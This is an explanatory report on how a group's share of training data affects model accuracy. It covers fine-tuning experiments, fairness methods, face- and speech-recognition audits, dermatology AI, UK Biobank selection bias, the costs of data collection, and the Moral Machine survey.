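Alloula and colleagues investigated why a group's share of the training data matters a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. They first trained a model on a random sample that included all groups. They then fine-tuned it on each of eleven mixes of the same size, with a group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran each mix nine times.

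Alloula and colleagues trained models on four datasets. The models had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, malignancy in images of skin lesions and toxicity in online comments. The researchers divided each of the last three datasets into groups in at least five ways, such as by patients' sex, the type of scanner or the topics that a comment mentioned.

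They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share rose, and averaged the slopes for the two groups in each division. A slope of 0.05 means accuracy is about five percentage points higher when the group supplies all the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of the averages for fine-tuning the whole model and for fine-tuning only its last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into an answer.

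| Data and division | Slope, last layer only | Slope, whole model |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: women or men | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| X-rays: white or non-white | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| X-rays: under or over 60 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| X-rays: side or frontal view | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Skin: men or women | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Skin: under or over 50 | −0.011 | 0.049 |
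| Skin: source of the images | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Skin: random halves | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Comments: mention of race or none | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation or none | 0.000 | 0.094 |

The slope for the random division of the skin images should be zero, so its measured value shows how much of a slope can be noise. By that standard, sex, race and age made no clear difference on the X-rays. But on the skin images, sex and age had slopes of about 0.05 when the whole model was fine-tuned, so the results do not support a general rule that demographic balance is unimportant. The skin dataset was also much smaller, and Alloula and colleagues found in tests on the X-rays that models were somewhat more sensitive to the mix of groups when they had less fine-tuning data.

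Even at a share of 0%, the model in this experiment had also already learned from the group in the first round of training. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch on each mix, the effect on the loss was up to ten times as large as with last-layer fine-tuning. This may partly explain why Larrazabal and colleagues found that the sex balance of X-ray training data had a clear effect. Their networks had previously learned only from ordinary photographs, so a network trained only on men's X-rays had no earlier training on women's.

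The groups are also coarse. The near-zero slope for white and non-white patients does not show that data from any particular ethnic group are dispensable, because "non-white" combines many groups whose differences could cancel out. In the comment data, comments are grouped by the topics they mention, regardless of who wrote them, so the large slope for sexual orientation is weak evidence of how well the model serves gay users. Every task also had only two possible answers.

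Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups gain more than others: the group was rare in the first round of training, the model initially did badly on it, or one answer was much more common than the other among its examples. None predicted the gains in every dataset. For instance, patients with a medical device visible on the X-ray made up only about a fifth of the original data, yet a larger share in last-layer fine-tuning barely helped them. For the comments, however, initial accuracy and the balance of answers each had a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value with the change in loss, though the calculation included only 12 groups.

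### How far apart a model places two groups

Their own explanation concerns how the model represents its inputs. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer turns that list into an answer. In the X-ray model, each representation had 1,024 numbers. Latent separation is the distance between two groups' representations, measured only between cases with the same correct answer, such as sick women and sick men.

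The theory measures this distance by total variation. For any set of possible representations, one can compare the probability that a member of each group falls in that set. The total variation distance is the largest such difference, so it is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Alloula and colleagues proved that if it is at most ε for each correct answer, then two models that share the same representations and differ only in the mix used to train their last layers satisfy

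|change in group accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

Accuracy here is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.002, a group's accuracy can change by at most 0.062, even if one training mix contains nobody from the group.

In the proof, a last layer divides the possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. A group's accuracy on sick patients is the probability that its sick patients fall in the "yes" region. Because all sick patients are a mixture of the two groups, if the groups differ by at most ε, each also differs from the mixture by at most ε. The model's accuracy on a group's sick patients is therefore within ε of its accuracy on all sick patients, and the same argument applies to healthy patients. Each of the two models can add a discrepancy of up to ε, so the change in a group's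 accuracy between them is within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy.

This guarantee applies only when the groups are close together and does not imply that groups far apart will be sensitive to the mix. The evidence that they are is correlational. In all three real datasets, more widely separated groups tended to have steeper slopes. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch.

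The measured distances also only approximate ε. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance separately for each number in a representation and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers relate to each other, so this method can understate the true distance. Small samples overstate it. With only 1,000 skin images in the test set, even random halves appeared more than 0.25 apart, which made the limit on the change in accuracy greater than 0.5 and of little use.

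The digits are the clearest example. Alloula and colleagues coloured them red or green and trained a model to tell odd from even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the red and green digits had nearly the same representations. But the model has to distinguish the digits themselves, and its representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. As the theory predicts, accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when their share of the training data fell, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed. All three common explanations would have predicted no difference between dividing the data by digit and by colour, because both divisions had equal group sizes, equal initial accuracy and the same proportion of odd and even digits.

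To test whether separation causes sensitivity, the researchers added a penalty that pushed the groups' representations together during the first round of training on X-rays. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average change in accuracy across mixes fell from 0.010 to zero. However, overall accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.737, a loss of almost six percentage points to remove an effect of one point. A weaker model might also respond less to its training data for reasons other than reduced separation, so the result only suggests that separation causes sensitivity.

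The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which other teams had trained on more than a million images each. In both models, groups defined by view or scanning procedure were furthest apart, followed by groups defined by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, but balancing by sex or race had little effect.

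Developers with a limited budget could use such measurements to decide which data to collect first. They would still need some labelled examples from each group, so they could not use the method to judge whether they can safely leave out a group for which they have none. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the results as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised groups.

### Larger groups with worse results

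The largest group in a dataset does not always get the best results, which suggests that other factors can influence a group's error more than its share of the data. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write radiology reports from chest X-rays. White patients were the largest racial group in a US dataset, but none of the models did best on them. Most did best on Black patients, who supplied less than half as many images. In a Spanish dataset, patients over 65 were the largest age group but never had the best results.

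This comparison is between different groups, so it cannot show how well a model would serve white or Black patients if their own share of the training data changed. White patients might, for instance, be older or have conditions that are harder to describe. The comparison does show that group size does not reliably predict which patients a model serves badly.

Bhosale and colleagues then tried to narrow the gaps in the US dataset. Besides reweighting, they used resampling, which evens out group sizes by repeating examples from small groups and dropping some from large ones. Their own method, FairLLaVA, penalises the model when a small classifier can work out a patient's race, age or sex from its representations. The table shows the gap in score between the best-served and worst-served groups. The score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the medical findings in the model's report with those in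 the radiologist's.

| Method | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.20 | 19.97 | 2.23 | 29.80 |
| Reweighting | 5.27 | 8.58 | 1.10 | 20.76 |
| Resampling | 7.66 | 7.49 | 0.60 | 25.55 |
| FairLLaVA | 3.50 | 5.60 | 0.47 | 28.52 |

Resampling reduced the age gap but increased the race gap, and both traditional methods lowered the overall score more than FairLLaVA did. The result depends on the measure. On another score, which counts clinically significant errors, the race gap was 8.02 without correction, 15.25 with resampling and 9.97 with FairLLaVA. The gaps are uncertain because some racial groups in the test set were small, with 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian patients in one analysis.

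### The objection to removing group information

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing every trace of group membership from a model's representations can create new bias, even if the training mix matters less when groups look alike inside a model. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If representations have the same distribution in both groups, the model must diagnose the disease in the same proportion of each. If it diagnoses 20% of each, it misses at least 10 in every 100 members of the first group and wrongly diagnoses at least 10 in every 100 members of the second. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is, here 20 percentage points.

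A milder approach aligns the groups only among people with the same outcome, as Alloula and colleagues did in their measurements. This allows diagnosis rates to differ and gives both groups the same rates of missed cases and false alarms. But if sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, aligning the groups hides that difference. It also usually means that a predicted risk of, say, 70% no longer means the same thing in both groups.

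Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on five datasets of personal records and two X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from one group to make the outcome rates more unequal. On the Dutch dataset, full alignment lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.05 to 0.31. Alignment within outcomes left AUROC at 0.89 and narrowed the gap to 0.03.

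The effects on X-rays were smaller. For fluid in the lungs, full alignment lowered AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83, and the gap in error rates between men and women shrank from 0.10 to 0.05. The harm was in the predicted risks, where the difference between the sexes in how far the average prediction departed from the true rate grew from 0.01 to 0.10. But a classifier could still recover patients' sex from the representations with an AUROC of 0.62, down from 0.98, so these tests did not measure the effect of removing that information completely. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods helped because they did not remove all of it.

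FairLLaVA's penalty does not account for the diagnosis, so the objection applies to it. Bhosale and colleagues did check whether the method erased real differences in disease. For findings present in at least 70% of a group's reports, the frequency in the model's reports was within eight percentage points of the true frequency. This is reassuring for common findings, but the check did not cover rarer diseases.

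### Rare answers from English learners

A group can have a reasonable share of the data overall and still have very few examples with a particular label. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic scoring of short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Human raters had marked each answer 0, 1 or 2. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers received the top mark, so a scoring model has few examples of excellent answers written by English learners.

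Wang, Wu and colleagues chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each. They trained models on 1% of the training portion, or roughly 1,400 answers per question, to imitate the shortage of answers on smaller tests. Human scorers gave the top mark to English learners less often than to other students, and the models widened this gap on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

They then added 20 top-scoring answers in learners' English to the training data. These were real answers, copies of answers already in the data, paraphrases by the language model GPT-4o, or synthetic answers. GPT-4o made the synthetic answers by rewriting other students' top answers in the style of English learners, and a second model filtered out those that looked artificial. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the gap in top marks.

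| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

Averaged over the five questions, the extra gap fell from 1.19 points to 0.90 with real answers and 0.67 with synthetic ones. It was 1.17 with copies and 1.31 with paraphrases. Copies change the proportion of top marks among learners just as much as real answers do, so their small effect suggests that the models needed new examples rather than more weight on old ones. But the results often varied between training runs by as much as the differences in the table, and nothing helped on question 4.

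The experiment also cannot isolate the value of learners' own answers, because no model received 20 extra top answers from fluent English speakers. Synthetic answers worked at least as well as real ones on most questions. For this kind of prediction, developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a group's data without collecting more from its members.

That depends on the human marks being correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the models against those marks, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would add nothing to the gap. If the raters had marked good answers down because of unfamiliar English, the model would learn to do the same, and training it on more answers with the same faulty marks would make it do so more consistently.

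## Audits of systems in use and studies of volunteer datasets

An audit tests a finished system on people from several groups and compares the error rates. Auditors rarely see the training data. They give the system photographs or recordings whose correct answers they know and count the mistakes. Unlike an experiment that varies a group's share of the training data, an audit examines products already in use, but it cannot show why error rates differ between groups. The differences could come from under-representation in the training data, poor images or sound, harder cases, faulty labels, or the threshold at which the system declares a match.

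### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. This task is face analysis, not face recognition, which tries to identify the person. About 80% of the faces in one existing test set and 86% in another were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker-skinned women and still score well on either set. Buolamwini and Gebru instead used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

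Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. The table shows each program's error rate.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
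| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit had all released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The two companies audited for the first time had error rates above 20% on the same group. This difference suggests that publicity made vendors act, although the first three may also have tuned their programs to a test they knew about.

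The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes Microsoft's improvement to more balanced data. Microsoft said at the time that it had also improved the classifier, so the before-and-after figures cannot be used to isolate the effect of the data. The new version got nearly all the photographs right, so they were not simply too hard to classify.

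Face analysis has continued to improve. Demographic gaps are also smaller in newer programs that estimate a person's age, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### Face recognition and the choice of threshold

A face-recognition program computes a similarity score for two photographs and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more false negatives.

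The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured demographic gaps in commercial face recognition programs since 2019. In the tests described in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each program's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then calculates the false match rate separately by region of birth, age and sex, comparing only people who share all three.

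False-positive rates differ widely between demographic groups. For the most accurate program as of March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found a false-match rate of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten most accurate programs, the rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. False negatives varied much less between groups.

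Some of these ratios are uncertain because narrow groups have less data, and dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. Filing errors can also distort the ratios. If a visa photograph is filed under the wrong name, a correct match will look like a false one, and such errors may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the Federation that in practice the company finds a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups.

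The gaps have persisted as accuracy has improved. Among companies that had submitted several versions, the Federation found that some had greatly reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years, while for others it had stayed the same or grown. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic disparities were still present in the September 2026 results.

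### Who is in the database

Police usually compare one photograph with a whole database, often called a gallery, and each extra face in it is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an approximate formula for the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery produces a false match:

false-positive rate for group i ≈ n_1 × f_i1 + n_2 × f_i2 + …

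Here n_j is the number of gallery photographs from group j, and f_ij is the rate at which the program falsely matches a member of group i with a member of group j. In NIST's example, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The program falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons, two men once in 10 million, and never a woman with a man. The false-positive rate is then 20,000 / 100,000 = 20% for women and 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.8% for men. If police search for 1,000 people of each sex, they get about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men.

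The formula also shows that a group's false positives rise with its share of the gallery, whereas more training data from that group should lower them. In one case NIST reports, searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, but the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. Dividing each rate by the group's size in the gallery, as NIST does to estimate the underlying confusion rate, reduces the ratio to about 59. In another case the ratio for West African women was 19, but the gallery held only 10,675 of them, so the same adjustment raises it to about 50.

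NIST warns that the formula does not fit every program. Some programs adjust scores to the gallery or compare the photograph with only some of the faces in it, and some of these keep false positives stable as the gallery grows.

A dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition system, involved both the threshold and the gallery. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that the system had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to photographs of people who had been arrested, and people of colour were overrepresented among the 28. As the Federation recounts, Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80% rather than the 99% it recommended for police work, and that people of colour might have been overrepresented in the gallery too. The testers answered that a dangerous default setting was itself a problem.

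### The British police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a British government test of the program that police use to search the Police National Database, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 police custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups. Because the gallery was balanced and the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp, neither imbalance nor blur can easily explain the results.

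With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold. The table gives the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 and the proportion of people the program correctly found at 0.9.

| Group | False positives at 0.8 | Correctly found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

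At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the combined rate for Black people understates the rate for Black women. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, and the test ran about ten searches per person, so a few women with easily confused faces could have shifted the rate considerably. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program missed about 8% of the people it should have found.

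The two columns suggest different problems for different groups. Asian volunteers had more false positives than white volunteers but were also found more often, as would happen if the program gave higher scores to all pairs of Asian faces. A stricter threshold for that group could offset this. Black volunteers had more false positives than white volunteers and were found less often, so a stricter threshold would reduce their false positives but make the program miss even more of them.

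These errors mainly affect people in the gallery, who may become suspects because they resemble a stranger. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, and that two people check any match. It also says that at the threshold police used, the program found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. Since the rate at a threshold of 0.9 was only 91.9%, police must have used a lower one. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

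The Home Office was also using an old version of Cognitec's software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had reached version 5.9 and said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. In November 2026, police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The Guardian*, adds that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some users had searched with photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

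In live facial recognition systems, which scan passers-by, a small change in the match threshold can affect demographic bias. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's system gave 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6. Ten were false, which is 0.0003% of the faces scanned, or about 0.5% of the alerts, and too few to compare demographic groups. In an earlier laboratory test of NeoFace, the algorithm the force uses, a significant imbalance against Black people began to appear at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Computer Weekly.

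### Did the training data cause the face-recognition gaps?

The way a photograph was taken is often enough to explain a false negative. NIST notes that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and that a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. However, *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that photographs with poor quality scores do not always lead to failed matches.

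False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes this partly to training data that lack diversity and partly to developers who do not train their programs to equalise false positives. A program trained on few faces from a group may learn what those faces have in common without learning how to tell them apart. NIST's explanation is an inference, because it tests finished programs and companies seldom disclose their training data.

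According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2011 comparison found that face recognition programs from Western developers were more accurate on white faces than on East Asian ones, while programs from East Asian developers showed the reverse. If East Asian faces were harder to recognise, or the photographs of them were worse, both sets of programs should have been less accurate on them. Differences in the developers' training data are the most likely explanation, although nobody varied the data while keeping everything else fixed.

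Other studies have found that balanced training data do not make results equal, and that less balanced data sometimes give smaller gaps. Groups with equal numbers of images can still differ in other ways. The dataset BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of images from four racial categories, but Asian and Indian faces appear larger in the images than the others do. Hairstyles, beards and lighting may also differ between groups. Under-representation probably contributes to the false-positive gaps, but the published evidence does not show how much.

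### Speech recognition

Auditors of speech recognisers measure the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rate was at least 50%, high enough to make a transcript nearly useless, for more than a fifth of the clips from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of the clips from white speakers.

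Koenecke and colleagues considered whether the gap came from the recognisers' acoustic models, which link sounds to words, or their language models, which estimate which words are likely to follow one another. The gap did not shrink when Black and white speakers said exactly the same phrase, as it should have if unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary had confused the language models. This suggests that the acoustic models were the source. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American English in a person's speech.

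The recordings came from collections made in different parts of the country, so sound quality could explain some of the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues matched the samples on age, sex and clip length, but could not match them on room or microphone. The link between dialect and error rate is harder to explain by sound quality. Too little African American speech in the training data would account for it. Koenecke and colleagues recommended collecting more, but could not test this remedy because they had no access to the training data.

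For many of the world's languages, developers had almost no recordings. In 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, and reported that it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. In the remaining languages, about 350, it got at least 10% wrong. A language's average can also hide a high error rate in one of its dialects.

### Skin images

A dermatology audit by Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, also tried a remedy. It tested three programs on 656 photographs from Stanford clinics. Biopsies had confirmed each diagnosis, so the labels did not depend on how a condition looked to a doctor. To keep harder cases from distorting the comparison, the researchers matched patients with light and dark skin on type of diagnosis, age, sex and date of the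 photograph. The table gives the AUROC for telling malignant from benign conditions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Program | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three programs did poorly even on light skin, probably in part because doctors take biopsies when a diagnosis is uncertain. When Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned two of the programs on some of the new photographs, the gap between light and dark skin closed. This is better evidence that under-representation caused the gap than an audit usually provides, since the photographs of dark skin evidently contained enough information for a diagnosis. But the new photographs also had biopsy-confirmed labels and came from the same clinics as the test images, so the range of skin tones may not explain all of the improvement.

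Label errors are a serious alternative explanation for the programs' worse performance on dark skin. Dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye also did worse on dark skin, and many training sets use such judgments as labels, so a program can learn the dermatologists' mistakes.

Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) measured doctors' errors in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin diseases across skin tones*. Specialists were right 38% of the time when working from photographs alone, and general doctors 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from a program designed to perform evenly across skin tones raised accuracy by more than a third in both groups, but widened the gap between light and dark skin among general doctors. A program that is equally accurate for different groups of patients can therefore still lead to less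 accurate diagnoses for some of them, depending on how doctors use its advice.

### Who volunteers for UK Biobank

Medical datasets can also leave people out because they did not volunteer. UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on about half a million British adults, roughly one in twenty of those it invited. Its participants are older, healthier and better off than the UK population, and slightly more of them are women, according to *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues, 2026). Participants with schizophrenia have milder symptoms, better outcomes and a lower inherited risk than is typical for people with the diagnosis, so a model trained on them would learn little about severe illness.

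Genome-wide association studies look for DNA variants linked to a trait. An unrepresentative sample can still give a correct estimate of that link if taking part does not depend on the relationship between the variant and the trait, but the estimate can be wrong when the variant and the trait both affect who volunteers.

Suppose a population has 1,000 people in each of the four groups below, so half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers of a variant are ill. In study A, 2% of ill non-carriers take part, and carrying the variant and being healthy each add 4 percentage points. In study B, the starting rate is also 2%, but each factor triples the participation rate.

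| Group | Population | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant, healthy | 1,000 | 100 | 180 |
| Variant, ill | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| No variant, healthy | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| No variant, ill | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

In study A, 60 of 160 carriers are ill (37.5%), compared with 20 of 80 non-carriers (25%), so the variant appears to raise the risk of disease although it has no effect. In study B, 25% of both groups are ill, and the study correctly finds no association. But a model trained on its data would predict a 25% risk for people whose real risk is 50%. A biased sample can therefore give the right answer about an association and still give wrong predictions of individual risk. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would make the estimates in both studies more precise but would not correct either error.

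Barry and colleagues describe a real case of distortion in UK Biobank, where the link between body weight and variants that raise the risk of type 2 diabetes changes depending on whether people with diabetes are over- or under-represented in the sample. Survival also affects who is in the sample. A variant that shortens life will be scarce among older participants, because many carriers died before they could enrol.

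Researchers can check a volunteer genetic dataset for participation bias by looking for variants outside the sex chromosomes that are more common in participants of one sex. These variants cannot determine a person's sex, so a difference suggests that the variant, or something linked to it, affects willingness to take part differently in men and women. No single check is conclusive, and finding no difference does not rule out bias.

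### Correcting for people who did not volunteer

The usual correction is a form of importance weighting, in which each participant gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a person like them takes part. In study A the weights would be 10, 16.7, 16.7 and 50, which brings each group back to 1,000 people and removes the false association. In practice, researchers must estimate these probabilities from measured characteristics. Barry and colleagues cite work by Schoeler and co-authors in which weighted UK Biobank data closely matched the census, and the weighting changed some genetic associations and revealed new ones.

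Weighting fails when participation depends on something nobody measured. It also cannot represent people who had no chance of taking part, which may include those who are homeless or living in institutions. In these cases it still changes the estimates, which can give the false impression that the bias has gone.

An alternative from economics, the Heckman correction, models participation and the trait together and allows for some unmeasured influences. It needs a variable that affects participation but not the trait, and it assumes that the unexplained parts of both follow a joint normal distribution. Mignogna and co-authors applied it to scores from a reasoning test that UK Biobank gave at follow-up. After correction, 3 of 11 genetic associations remained significant, and the estimated effects were on average 15% smaller. A 15% reduction would not normally make eight associations lose significance,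 so much of the loss probably came from the greater uncertainty of the corrected estimates.

### Patients who disappear after recruitment

People who take part may still be left out of the final dataset, because researchers remove records that look incomplete or unreliable. In hospital data, this tends to remove healthy people. *Sick Patients Have More Data* (Weiskopf, Rusanov and Weng, 2013) found that patients in poorer health had more complete electronic records, since each visit and test adds an entry.

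Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are seriously ill, and a filter keeps only patients with several recent blood tests. If 80% of the seriously ill and 30% of the others pass, the filter keeps 16 seriously ill patients and 24 others out of every 100. The proportion who are seriously ill doubles to 40%, even though the hospital recorded everyone. A model may later have too little information about the excluded patients to give any answer for them, which Tucker calls algorithmic exclusion.

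The categories on a form can cause similar losses. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) examined data collection in a Spanish research programme on diseases of ageing. A study of hearing loss had used standard occupational categories with no entry for homemakers. When researchers added one, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. Under the original categories, a rule that discarded anyone without a valid occupation would have removed these women.

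Most participants in the programme lived in cities, because the hospitals were there, and one study recruited at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. Healthy volunteers were often younger than patients, so a model could learn to recognise age instead of disease. The team also had to shorten some tests that participants found too demanding. Arias-Duart and colleagues did not measure any model's performance, so these problems are reasons to expect unequal errors rather than evidence of them.

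Genetic researchers using UK Biobank also often filter by ancestry, keeping only participants whose DNA indicates white British ancestry, about 409,000 of the 488,000 with genetic data. A variant and a disease can both be more common in one ancestry group without any causal link between them, and the filter guards against such misleading associations. But it also means the researchers leave out one participant in six, including nearly everyone UK Biobank recruited from an ethnic minority.

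### What it costs to collect more

People in an underrepresented group may not want more data collected from them, even to make a system fairer. In 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a set of about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, meant to make face analysis fairer. NBC News found that people in the pictures had not been asked for permission. The same year, the *New York Daily News* reported that people collecting faces for Google under contract had sought out homeless people with dark skin and offered them $5 gift cards, sometimes without making clear that the contractors were recording their faces. Google suspended the work.

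The British police test shows a similar contrast on a smaller scale. Its 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, gave informed consent. The gallery photographs were of people whom police had detained and could photograph without their consent. Inspectors later found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

A group may also have reason to object to the system itself. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Chinese government uses face recognition widely to monitor Uyghurs. More Uyghur faces in the training data would probably spare some people from being misidentified, but would also make the monitoring more effective. People who do not want to be tracked may be safer when the system fails to recognise them.

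Some corrections for non-participation raise a consent problem. The Heckman method needs data on people who did not take part, which researchers sometimes obtain from population registers, so people who declined may be included in the analysis anyway. Weighting to published census totals avoids this because it does not require individual records of people who declined.

Developers can sometimes reduce harm without collecting more training data. NIST advises users to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. This requires a test sample like the one the British laboratory recruited, with a few hundred consenting people instead of millions of scraped photographs. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 removed every false positive, but the program failed to find 13% of the Black volunteers and 9% of the white volunteers.

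## Surveys of moral preferences: the Moral Machine

Unlike in face recognition, researchers have no set of correct answers for whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, so they have to ask people what they prefer. The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website that a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on it, in ten languages.

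### Thirteen crashes

Each user saw drawings of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. If the car stayed on course, it would kill one set of characters, and if it swerved, it would kill another. The user clicked on the outcome they thought the car should choose. Each set had one to five characters from a list of 20, which included a girl, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

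A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. Twelve contrasted the two sides by age, sex, fitness, social status, species or number, with two dilemmas for each, and one was entirely random. The program also randomly chose which side would die if the car did nothing, whether one side was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put the number of possible dilemmas at about 26 million.

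To estimate the effect of age, the researchers split each dilemma into two records, one per side, each showing whether the user spared that side. They then subtracted the proportion of older sides that users spared from the proportion of younger sides that users spared. Because the program assigned the other circumstances at random, older characters were as likely as younger ones to be passengers or to be standing in the car's path, and the effects of these circumstances cancel out over millions of dilemmas. The difference, called the average marginal component effect, can range from −1 to 1 and was 0.49 for age. Users had to spare one side or the other, so the two proportions add up to 1, and users therefore spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side about 25.5%.

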